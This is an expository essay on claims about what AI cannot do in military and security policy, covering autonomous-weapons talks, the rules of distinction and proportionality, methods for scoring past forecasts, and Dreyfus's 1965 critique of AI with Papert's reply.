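# Claims about what AI cannot do in military and security policy, and how they turned out

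## What a capability-limitation claim is and how policy comes to rest on one

A capability-limitation claim is a statement, made to inform policy, that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot do a stated task, or cannot do it well enough. Since the 1960s, scientific advisers, expert witnesses and diplomats have made such claims to governments about tasks including translating documents, shooting down missiles and telling soldiers from farmers. Governments have relied on these claims to set budgets, write military doctrine and take positions in treaty talks. The claims appeal to officials because accepting that a machine cannot do something spares them from deciding who may own it, how much to spend on it or how to defend against it.

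### The parts of a claim

Nobody could check the claim "Computers cannot recognise targets" as it stands. A checkable claim has five parts. The task is what the machine is supposed to do. The conditions are the circumstances in which it must do the task, such as the weather, the time available and whether an enemy is trying to fool it. The standard is the level of performance under those conditions that would count as doing the task. The horizon is how long the speaker means the claim to hold, if the speaker says. The assumed method is the kind of machine the speaker has in mind.

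Another version of the claim is that no program built from hand-written rules will, within ten years, find tanks under trees in aerial photographs as reliably as a trained analyst. It has all five parts but is much narrower than it first looks. If somebody builds a program in the third year that learns from examples and finds every tank, the claim is still true as worded, because it concerned hand-written rules. But a minister who took it as a statement about computers in general would have made a serious mistake.

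The method is probably the easiest part of a claim to leave out, because people naturally assume that current machines represent all machines. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, surveyed the software that armed forces use or may soon use, and concluded that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. Knowing the faults of a language model that answers office email, for example, is little help in judging software that picks out vehicles for a missile. They want people to drop the word "AI" from these debates as far as possible. That may go further than necessary, since the word does little harm when a speaker names the system and the task.

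One of their own doubts shows what happens when a part is missing. It concerns the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile with software that can lock on to a fixed target without an operator. The developers trained the software on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that, as film, those images would run for somewhere between 3.7 and 9.25 hours, and they question whether that is enough to make the missile reliable. The doubt has a named system, a task and a method. It has no standard: how many wrong locks in a hundred would be too many, and how many would a human gunner make? (Running time is also a poor measure of training, because developers can choose still images for their variety, as the paper half concedes.)

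### Forecasts, moral objections and intentions

People often confuse capability-limitation claims with three other kinds of statement. All four appear in *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The report's capability-limitation claim is that such weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards" for protecting civilians.

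The same report includes a forecast by some military and robotics experts that the weapons would arrive within 20 to 30 years. This forecast is about when the weapons will exist, not how well they will work. A weapon could arrive on time and still break the law, which is roughly what Human Rights Watch expected. Its arrival would therefore not refute the claim, and a missed date would not confirm it, since a weapon can be late simply because nobody funded it.

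Human Rights Watch also raised a moral objection, appealing to the Martens Clause, a provision dating from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 that invokes the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. One way to tell a moral objection from a capability claim is to ask whether the speaker would withdraw it if the machine did the task perfectly. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide who dies would not. Some objections even gain force as the machines improve. Human Rights Watch worried, for instance, that leaders would go to war more readily once their own soldiers no longer faced death, and that worry is greatest for weapons that work well.

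Statements of intention are the easiest to misread as claims about capability. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it "currently has no intention to develop" weapons that could fire with no person in the chain of command. The US Department of Defense wrote that humans would keep control over decisions to use force "for the foreseeable future". That phrase describes a plan, which the department could change without any advance in engineering, although it sounds like a technical forecast. Human Rights Watch, which quoted both statements, welcomed them and pointed out that neither ruled out a later change of policy.

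### The argument from a limit to a policy

The usual argument has this form, where T stands for some task:

1. AI cannot do T.
2. The policy is justified only if AI cannot do T.
3. So the policy is justified.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because "only if" makes the limit necessary for the policy, and a necessary condition may not be enough. For example, an outdoor concert is a good idea only if the evening is dry, but a dry evening alone is not a reason to hold a concert. An advocate also needs to assume, often without saying so, that everything else the policy requires is already in place, including money, legal authority and the lack of a better alternative.

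The second line does imply, by itself, that if AI can do T, the policy is not justified. A capability premise is a capability-limitation claim that must be true for a policy to be justified, so any advance that makes the premise false also removes the policy's justification.

Not every claim that people cite for a policy is a capability premise. A government might ban a weapon both because the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians and because the country's citizens find killing by machine abhorrent. If the second reason is enough by itself, line 2 is false for that government, which would keep the ban even if the weapon could make the distinction without error. The way to find out whether a policy depends on the claim is to ask officials what they would do if they learned tomorrow that AI can do T.

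A capability-limitation claim may also cover a shorter period than the policy based on it. If an adviser says that AI will not be able to do something for the next five years, the government has grounds for a five-year policy, but warships and treaties last for decades. If nobody reviews the claim after five years, the policy stays in place even though the claim no longer supports it.

Governments can accept the same claim about what AI cannot do and still adopt different policies, so scepticism about AI is not necessarily cautious or dovish. Suppose that advisers in four coastal states all report, correctly, that no software can tell a fishing boat from a disguised gunboat at night. The first state bans unattended shore guns because they would sink fishermen. The second lets its companies export the software without a licence because a foreign navy could do little with it. The third cuts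 the research budget. The fourth changes nothing and continues to hide its own gunboats among the fishing fleet. If the software later becomes able to tell the boats apart, the first state must defend its ban on other grounds or drop it, while the second will already have let the software be sold abroad and cannot get it back.

### Kinds of "cannot"

In military and security policy the word "cannot" has stood for at least eight different limits:

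- Not in principle: no improvement of the technology in question could ever remove the limit.
- Not in the foreseeable future: the limit may fall one day, but nobody can see a route there that would justify spending or planning now.
- Never to be trusted: the system might work, but nobody could be confident of that before the day it had to.
- Not lawfully: the machine can find something and fire at it, but its user could not keep to the laws of war.
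- Not yet: the machine does not exist, or makes too many mistakes today, and the speaker leaves the future open.
- Not without a human: a person and a machine working together will do the task better than the machine by itself.
- No help to an attacker: someone planning an attack, for example with a biological weapon, gains nothing important from AI that they could not get by other means.
- Not alone: AI can assist with steps of an operation such as a cyberattack, but skilled people have to carry the operation through.

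Different evidence counts against each kind of claim. A single success, at any date, refutes a claim that something is impossible in principle, provided the machine used the technology the speaker had in mind. A claim that a system can never be trusted is harder to refute, because one successful trial doesn't show whether the system would work the next time. A claim that a machine cannot do something yet is compatible with one doing it next year, so the claim is safe to make but a poor basis for long-lasting policy.

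### Where people make these claims

Many of the claims come from advisory panels, groups of outside specialists whom a ministry or agency asks for a written judgement, often on whether a line of research deserves more money. A panel has time to state the conditions and the period its claim covers, although a busy official may read only the summary. In a legislative hearing, legislators question witnesses before voting on a law or a budget, and a witness with a few minutes to answer may well leave out the qualifications.

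The diplomatic venue is Geneva, where states meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty, adopted in October 1980 and in force since 1983, aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or that strike civilians indiscriminately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a framework of general provisions to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another. The parties adopted the blinding-laser protocol in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon. Delegates who want to ban a weapon that early have to argue from predictions about what it will and will not be able to do.

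Since 2017 the parties have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, which adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. The 128 parties decide by consensus and have not agreed on a treaty. The legal news service Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) that, at the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the group 2027 and 2028 to work out an "international instrument", and will decide afterwards whether it is to be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation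 mandate".

When governments decide by consensus, a claim offered as grounds for a treaty has to persuade all of them, or at least leave none willing to object, while a claim offered as a reason to wait has to persuade only one government.

### Autonomous weapons and the two rules of war

Much of the disagreement in Geneva is about whether the existing laws of war are sufficient, but some of it is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The UN guidance that Jurist cites covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Wood and colleagues are right that weapons meeting this broad definition have existed for decades; their examples include the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radars. But Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. It classed as merely "automatic" the Phalanx, a ship's gun that the US Navy first installed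 in 1980 and that can detect and fire on incoming missiles by itself. Its reason was that the gun works in a structured setting, not an open one. A claim about "autonomous weapons" might therefore be about a gun from 1980 or a machine that nobody has built.

Weapons also differ in how much humans are involved. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself, but a supervisor can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without human input. The last two categories can overlap. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as out of the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter, and quoted one writer's estimate that the operator of a land-based version of the Phalanx has half a second to overrule it.

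Distinction, one of two rules of war that come up repeatedly, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists it among the rules that bind states through their settled practice, whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. How hard the rule is to follow depends on the target. A warship is a military object wherever it sails, but a civilian loses protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The same person in the same clothes may therefore be a lawful target in the morning and not in the afternoon.

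Proportionality is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. According to *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), state practice has established the rule both for wars between states and for other armed conflicts. The attacker must judge proportionality before the attack, based on what it expects to happen, and no numerical threshold defines "excessive". Courts and armed forces ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided. Henckaerts also lists a rule that the attacker must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive, which is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody is watching.

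Neither rule specifies an acceptable error rate, so anyone who claims that AI cannot comply has to supply the standard. The choice between perfection, the reasonable commander and the average frightened nineteen-year-old soldier makes a great difference. The conditions of use matter just as much. The duties fall on the parties to the conflict, so the question is whether commanders can still meet them when using a given machine in a given place. A weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier would be unlawful in a crowded market but might be lawful against warships in an empty stretch of ocean.

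## How to decide whether a claim was right

To score a complete claim, one asks whether a machine did the stated task, to the stated standard and under the stated conditions, before the horizon ran out. But many claims are incomplete, and in some cases nobody ever built the machine, so a scorer needs more answers than "right" and "wrong". Five outcomes cover most cases:

- Overturned: a system met the standard under the stated conditions within the horizon. The evidence is a named system, a date and a record of what the system did, which for a claim about reliability means a long run of trials.
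- Held: the horizon passed, people made serious attempts, and no system met the standard. The evidence has to include the attempts.
- Partly overturned: a system did some of the task, or did all of it under easier conditions than the speaker named. The scorer has to say which part fell.
- Untested: nobody built the system, or nobody put it to the relevant test.
- Too vague to score: neither the speaker's words nor the debate around them supply a standard that two scorers would apply in the same way.

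An untested claim is easy to mistake for a correct one. Suppose an adviser tells a ministry that a machine is impossible, so the ministry cuts the funding and the machine never appears. The adviser then looks right because the advice led to the cut.

### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

The closest thing to a test of many such claims at once is probably *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two officials at the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works from the 1990s that predicted the military technology of 2020 and kept five: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an Army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. After discarding vague statements and those about purely naval or air operations, they had 81 forecasts, including one that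 a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

Ten senior Army scientists then judged the forecasts independently, each keeping to fields they knew. They made 637 assessments, scoring each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit in between. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view instead of the average and gave more weight to the assessors who knew the subject best.

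The assessors counted a technology as available if, in any country, it had reached Technology Readiness Level 8 on the US Department of Defense's scale (an actual system exists and has passed its tests), was on sale, or was in operational use, even as an experiment. Kott and Perconti did not require level 9, success on real missions, because that depends on whether a war breaks out.

The forecasts' mean accuracy was 0.76. The 38 about information technologies (sensing, command and control, cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies such as weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 4 per cent of the time, even when only forecasts scoring above one half count as correct.

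Other studies of long-range forecasting have produced very different figures, partly because they defined success differently. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a predicted machine existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues (2013), whom they cite, required the event to occur close to the predicted year, within 30 per cent of the forecast's length, and found that only 14 per cent of forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Under that rule, a machine predicted for twenty years' time had to appear between the fourteenth year and the twenty-sixth, so one that appeared in the tenth counted as a failure.

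*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) also found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. It reviewed a hundred innovations that the futurologists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication. The economist John Kay, reviewing the same list, thought that projecting the past pace of change forward from 1966 would have overestimated progress in every field except electronics, where it would have underestimated it.

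If most of the promised information technologies arrived, a sceptic who denied each promise would have been wrong most of the time.

### What the average leaves out

It would be a mistake, though, to read 0.76 as a measure of how well claims about limits turn out. Only five of the 81 statements deny that something will happen, and all five come from O'Hanlon. They concern laser weapons, electromagnetic guns, battery-driven vehicles, lighter tanks and networks able to carry images around the battlefield. Kott and Perconti published no separate scores for them. Their average therefore describes, almost entirely, how often promised machines arrived. (A rare study with as many denials as promises, by Parente and Anderson-Parente in 2011, found 13 of 18 thirty-year forecasts correct, but the subject was mental health care.)

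Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived but that no one in their sample had forecast. They call this perhaps the more profound limitation of their study. A forecaster who makes three safe predictions and gets them all right scores a perfect 1, even if a dozen unmentioned weapons appear in the meantime.

One earlier review did count the omissions. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, asked senior Army scientists to grade a large forecasting study that the National Research Council finished for the Army in 1992. The scientists gave it a C. The study had entirely missed just under a quarter of the topics on their final list, including the World Wide Web, the spread of handheld satellite navigation and the use of robots against roadside bombs.

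Even that is not quite the number a policymaker needs, because failing to mention a technology is different from denying that it is possible. The 1992 panel never mentioned a World Wide Web, but it didn't tell the Army that one was impossible. To learn how often denials turn out to be wrong, somebody would have to collect explicit denials and check what happened in each case.

### O'Hanlon's forecasts and the laser

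O'Hanlon has come closest to doing this, for his own denials. In the late 1990s he argued against enthusiasts for a "revolution in military affairs", who wanted the Pentagon to spend more on new technology and less on keeping existing forces ready. In Brookings' *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*, he gave his doubts about sensors, armour and missile defence as reasons not to move the money. In a book published in 2000 he rated 29 technologies by how far they would advance by 2020. He expected revolutionary change in two (computer hardware and software), high change in eight and moderate change in the other 19.

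Eighteen years later, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) gave his own work an A-minus. That looks generous, since he revised ten of the 29 ratings, including all eight of the "high" ones. But his caution was largely justified. He changed only two of his 19 "moderate" ratings, those for missiles and radar, and seven of his ten revisions were downwards. His worst underestimates were of robotics and the vulnerability of military computers to attack. He attributes the first to having studied technologies one at a time, whereas drones came from combining several of them under the pressure of real wars.

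Kott and Perconti shortened the forecasts and removed the caveats, which can change a claim a good deal. Their wording of O'Hanlon's laser forecast is "Laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms". They also list him as predicting that tanks would be "no lighter than in the 1990s". His essay said only that the contest between armour and anti-tank weapons "shows few signs of allowing the drastic reductions in vehicle weight" that reformers wanted. A tank one tonne lighter than those of the 1990s would make the shortened forecast wrong, but it would be consistent with what he wrote.

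The laser forecast, as Kott and Perconti worded it, was wrong by their own test, which counted experimental use anywhere in the world. O'Hanlon himself noted in 2018 that smaller lasers had been mounted on ground vehicles. Someone who scored ground vehicles and fighters separately might call the forecast partly overturned, because the US Air Force did not expect even a prototype laser for its fighters until 2021.

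The verdict changes again if "available" means that an army can order the weapon in quantity. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*, reported a $464.8 million deal that the company called the first production contract for directed-energy weapons in US history. The deal came in September 2026, nearly six years after the forecast's horizon, so the forecast held by this standard in the United States. Optimists of the period did worse. *Attack at the Speed of Light*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in December 2002, predicted that some laser systems would be in operation before 2010.

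According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States deployed its first operational directed-energy weapon in 2014, aboard a ship, the USS Ponce. That deployment is irrelevant to the forecast, which covered only ground and air platforms.

No standard is correct for every purpose. An official deciding whether to equip a brigade with lasers in 2020 needed to know whether a factory could supply them, while one deciding whether to harden drones against an enemy's lasers had reason to worry about even a handful of experimental ones. The scorer should use the standard that the policy depended on and name it next to the verdict.

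### Claims with no end date

Unlike the laser forecast, some claims have no date attached, so the verdict depends on when somebody checks. The Army scientists whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed in 2008 reported that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, had "not taken hold, at least not in the Army". If someone had predicted in 1992 that such programs would be no use to soldiers, the prediction would have looked right in 2008 but would look weaker now that South Korea has the Cheongeom missile, whose software was trained on images.

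A claim without a horizon that is still standing has therefore not held. It is an incomplete observation: it has lasted so many years, and nobody knows how many more it will last. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and the same remedy works here. Count the years for which each claim has been exposed to possible refutation, add them up, and divide:

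rate of overturning = number of claims overturned ÷ total claim-years observed

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst in 2026 has five claims, all without horizons.

| Claim | Made | Overturned | Claim-years before 2016 | Claim-years since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1976 | 2006 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 1986 | 2018 | 30 | 2 |
| C | 1996 | still standing | 20 | 10 |
| D | 2016 | 2020 | 0 | 4 |
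| E | 2022 | still standing | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 3 | 80 | 20 |

Three claims proved wrong in 100 claim-years. If that rate were constant, a claim of this sort would last 33 years on average. Averaging only those three gives 22 years, which is too short because it leaves out the claims that had not proved wrong.

The rate in this example has risen sharply, however. Before 2016, one claim fell in 80 claim-years, or 1.25 per 100. Since then, two have fallen in 20 claim-years, or 10 per 100. If an official wants to rely on a similar claim for the next five years, the chance that it will fall in that time is 14 per cent at the overall rate and 39 per cent at the recent rate. Two events are very few to base a rate on, but if machines are improving quickly, the recent rate is still probably the better guide.

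A claim with a time horizon adds years to the sum only until that horizon passes. The sum excludes claims that nobody tested or that are too vague to score, because counting years in which nobody tried to build the machine would make the limit look more durable than it is. The simplest way to handle partly overturned claims is to do the calculation twice, once counting them as overturned and once as still standing.

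### Famous mistakes and forgotten successes

The formula's result depends on which claims go into it, and using only the claims everybody remembers can make forecasts look less accurate than they were. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) opens with two well-remembered claims. Vannevar Bush, who organised much of American wartime science, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. Thomas Watson of IBM is said to have estimated the world market for computers at about five. Kott contrasts such stories with a measured accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent for long-term military forecasts.

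People repeat these predictions because they were wrong. Correct sceptical predictions are less interesting, so people rarely retell them. One example comes from the 1990s, when some enthusiasts expected new sensors to make the oceans "transparent", which would have left submarines with nowhere to hide. O'Hanlon replied that no useful form of light or radio wave gets more than 100 to 200 metres through water, and that sonar was a mature technology. In 2018 he reported that submarines were still very hard to find.

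A list drawn from memory will contain too many overturned claims, so it will overstate how often such claims are overturned. The bias can also run the other way. A critic of military spending may remember many heavily promoted weapons that were cancelled and few sceptics who were wrong. Choosing the source of the claims before looking at the outcomes guards against both biases, for example by taking every witness at a certain hearing or every forecast in a certain book. Kott and Perconti did roughly this when they searched by date of publication and target year. A history of celebrated disputes can show how claims about limits fail or survive, but it is poor evidence of how often they do.

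### Standards raised after the fact

A speaker can often protect a failing claim by raising the standard for what would disprove it. Someone might have said in 2000 that there would be no laser weapons on vehicles, without saying what would count as one. Shown an experimental laser on a truck in 2018, they could answer that they meant a weapon in production. After the contract of September 2026, they could say they meant one that was ready to fight. That would protect the claim a little longer, since Bernstein (2026) reported in *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons* that the Army's first could be ready for operations in early 2028. Each of these standards is reasonable, but the speaker picks one only after seeing the result.

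Sometimes a success shows that the original test was bad. A program might pass a target-recognition trial because all the tanks in the photographs stood in sunshine. The speaker may then ask for a harder test, but should make it a new claim with a new date. The old claim counts as overturned if the program met the standard as stated, and the new one starts with zero claim-years.

Enthusiasts, by contrast, tend to lower the standard. In Aviation Week's *Directed Energy Proven, Ready To Scale, Pentagon Official Says*, the official says that the technology is ready and that the armed services only need to buy it. The technology may well be ready, but that would not disprove a claim that the services would have no lasers in wide use.

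## Claims that a computer cannot do something in principle: Dreyfus at RAND in 1965

The best-known in-principle claim about AI came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The RAND Corporation, a think tank the US Air Force had set up after the Second World War, wanted an outside view of its work on AI. According to Brey (2001), it found Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist on its staff. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* adds that Paul Armer, who hired him, expected an impartial critic. Dreyfus's attack surprised Armer, who delayed its publication but finally decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to withhold it.

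In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver early on and then spent centuries failing to make gold. His main target was Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. According to Technology's Stories, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell presented these predictions to the Operations Research Society of America, which had deep ties to the military. Three years later their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

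Dreyfus said that AI research was behind schedule, and he also argued that there were things digital computers could never do.

### The argument

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People do many tasks using three forms of information processing that computer programs lack.
2. A digital computer can handle only discrete, unambiguous information.
3. Nobody can put the information that people use into that form, because the attempt leads to an endless list, an endless regress or a circle.
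4. Some tasks require that information.
5. So no digital computer can do those tasks as people do.

Dreyfus called the first human form "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of things outside the centre of attention. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out", and he thought programs could only count out.

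People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Simon and his colleagues had written a logic program that planned its proofs by looking first at "essential" operations. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers themselves had classed eight of the twelve operations as essential and four as inessential, so the program needed no insight of its own.

The third form, "ambiguity tolerance", is the ability to use words only as precisely as the occasion requires. A parent who tells a child in a crowd to "stand near me" may mean pressed up close, while a scientist who says it to another at Los Alamos may mean a mile away.

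Dreyfus illustrated the endless list in the third premise with a bet on a horse race. The horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have quarrelled with the owner, and a machine that examined every such possibility would never finish. The regress comes from planning, because a program that decides what is relevant to a problem would need another program to decide what is relevant to that decision, and so on.

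Dreyfus illustrated the circle with the word "danger" in chess. A crude program might treat a piece as in danger whenever an enemy piece attacks it. A better definition would include how well the piece is defended, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is possible. But the program cannot determine whether a mate is possible without first identifying which pieces are in danger. He concluded that the programmer must choose between a crude definition, which gives poor play, and a full one, which sends the program into a loop. Human players avoid this choice because they define danger only as finely as the next move requires.

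### Papert's reply

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on MIT's AI project and so had an interest in the outcome, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that Dreyfus repeatedly mistook his own failure to think of a procedure for proof that none existed.

A problem can be circular and still have a solution. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, each unknown depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of a positive whole number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. The calculation ends because each step uses a smaller number, until it reaches 0, whose factorial is given.

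"Danger" can be defined the same way. At level 0, a piece is in danger if it has more attackers than defenders. At level 1, it is in danger if the opponent can win material by capturing it, taking into account which pieces are in danger at level 0. Each higher level uses the one below it, and the program stops when it runs out of time. Dreyfus said a computer "by definition" could not use this sort of good-enough definition.

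Papert replied to the horse race example that human gamblers don't know about the goldenrod either. A machine that ignores some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will another intelligent person. He called it the "superhuman human fallacy" to hold this against machines. His reply doesn't fully resolve the difficulty, because people do seem to be good at noticing which odd facts matter. Papert also admitted that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that had to understand speech or text.

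Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had put checkers and chess in different classes, partly because he thought a checkers program could explore "all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven. Looking twenty moves ahead would therefore mean checking 7²⁰ sequences, or about 80 million billion, which would take a computer some 2,500 years at a million sequences a second. Successful checkers programs, like chess programs, looked only some way ahead and then estimated who was winning. If the two games differed only in degree, a computer a thousand or a million times more powerful might do for chess what existing ones had done for checkers.

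### The four areas and what became of them

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas and predicted how far digital computers would get in each. His claim is unusually easy to check because a digital computer's success beyond those limits, at any date, counts against it.

| Area | Examples | Prediction in 1965 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic (meaning and context do not matter) | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Open to computers | Correct |
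| Non-formal | Everyday language, riddles, varied and distorted patterns | Wholly closed | Overturned for language, at least partly overturned for patterns |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, routine logic, reading typed pages | Open to computers | Correct |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, complex planning, harder theorems | Open only to a small extent | Overturned for chess, go and theorems; too vague to score for planning |

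Chess was the first test of Dreyfus's claims. He had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter reprinted the game with his sentence as the only comment. He protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction, and he had a point, since a program's win in 1967 does not refute a statement about 1965. The game was a bigger problem for his claim that the boundary "may be near". Papert asked whether a program that played creditable tournament chess was a significant development. If it was, Dreyfus's method of locating the boundary was unreliable, and if it was not, the boundary might lie beyond what most people can do.

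"Only to a small extent" is a vague standard, so the fairest test is the one Simon set, which was beating the best player in the world. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match, although his title was not at stake. Dreyfus was right to reject Simon's forecast of ten years, since it took forty, but he was wrong about the limit. Deep Blue won largely by counting out, the method Dreyfus had criticised. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, and on hardware that fast the method was good enough for chess.

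This did not work for go, which has far more possible moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. It had learned to judge positions by studying records of human games and playing against itself. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, notes that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, evaluates the board by pattern recognition, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by zeroing in.

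Dreyfus's argument about everyday language relied on a sentence from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel: "The box was in the pen." A reader who knows that a child has been looking for his toy box realises that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel said that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out. Language models now routinely do this, translate whole documents and solve riddles, so this part of the claim has been overturned.

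The outcome for image recognition is less clear. Programs that learn from labelled photographs can recognise faces and objects at odd angles and in bad light, which Dreyfus thought impossible for a digital machine. But they still fail on some pictures that people find easy, so anyone who requires human reliability on every picture would call this claim only partly overturned.

Wollowski judged in 2024 that systems based on neural networks outperformed people in games, translation and pattern recognition, three of the four fields that Dreyfus had described as stagnant, but not in the fourth, problem solving. That exception no longer holds for mathematics, because by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

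Logicians have proved that no program can decide, for every statement in the branch of logic called predicate calculus, whether the statement is valid. Papert mentioned this limit and added that humans cannot do this either. Dreyfus, by contrast, inferred the limits he claimed largely from the disappointing programs of the time.

### Where the argument went wrong

The main fault is in the second premise. A digital computer does work on discrete symbols, but the things those symbols represent need not be discrete or fully spelled out. As Papert put it, "x + y" is perfectly definite as a string of symbols but perfectly indefinite as a number.

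Neural networks rely on this difference. The computer follows exact instructions for arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, which training on examples has adjusted. Nobody writes a rule for when "pen" means a playpen. The network's interpretation of the word comes from the combined effect of many numbers, most of which have no meaning anyone could state.

Dreyfus had good evidence that programs built from hand-written rules would struggle with language and recognition, but he treated it as evidence about every program a digital computer could run.

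Dreyfus came close to seeing the gap at least twice. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including those in the brain, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. Those are practical obstacles, so by his own account the limit was not strictly one of principle. He also discussed a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that devised its own tests for recognising letters. He admitted that it showed the problem was "partially soluble", but gave it little weight because it handled only five letters. Learning from examples eventually worked, on a vastly larger scale.

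Papert did not foresee this either. He mocked "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, though their approach was arguably closer to today's neural networks than his was.

Dreyfus deserves much credit for his diagnosis of rule-based AI. He saw that early successes on simple tasks were little evidence of what AI could do on harder ones, and that context and ambiguity would be the main obstacles. Later experience supported his view. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that companies in the 1980s bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Some buyers found them "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or practice could make a program useless.

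Dreyfus also left room for machines "of an entirely different sort", and quoted with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks fit Shannon's description well, but they fall outside Dreyfus's exception because they run on digital chips, and he wrote that the machines he had in mind "could not be digital computers". His claim as worded has therefore been overturned, though a narrower reading of it, that hand-written rules would not produce fluent language, was right.

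### Did the paper affect defence funding?

In his 1965 RAND paper, Dreyfus urged the field to take stock "before we invest more time and money". He thought nothing could be done for the moment to build intelligent machines directly, and for the short run he recommended that people and computers work together. The paper carried a notice that its views were not those of RAND or its sponsors, and it seems to have had no effect on defence budgets.

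The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was the main funder of AI. According to the National Research Council, ARPA increased Stanford's funding in 1965, the year of the paper, and another centre of AI research opened at the Stanford Research Institute in 1966. At MIT, about a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of Project MAC, an ARPA programme on shared computing, went to AI.

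Conditions became stricter a few years later, but for other reasons. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over the ARPA office that funded AI and began asking for more reports and more tangible results. That year Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to projects with a "direct and apparent" military use. Even then, funding for the three leading universities hardly fell.

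American defence policy therefore never assumed the claim was true. If ARPA had accepted it and stopped funding work on language and recognition, the limit might have seemed real for longer.

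## Claims that there is no foreseeable prospect: translation, target recognition and driverless vehicles

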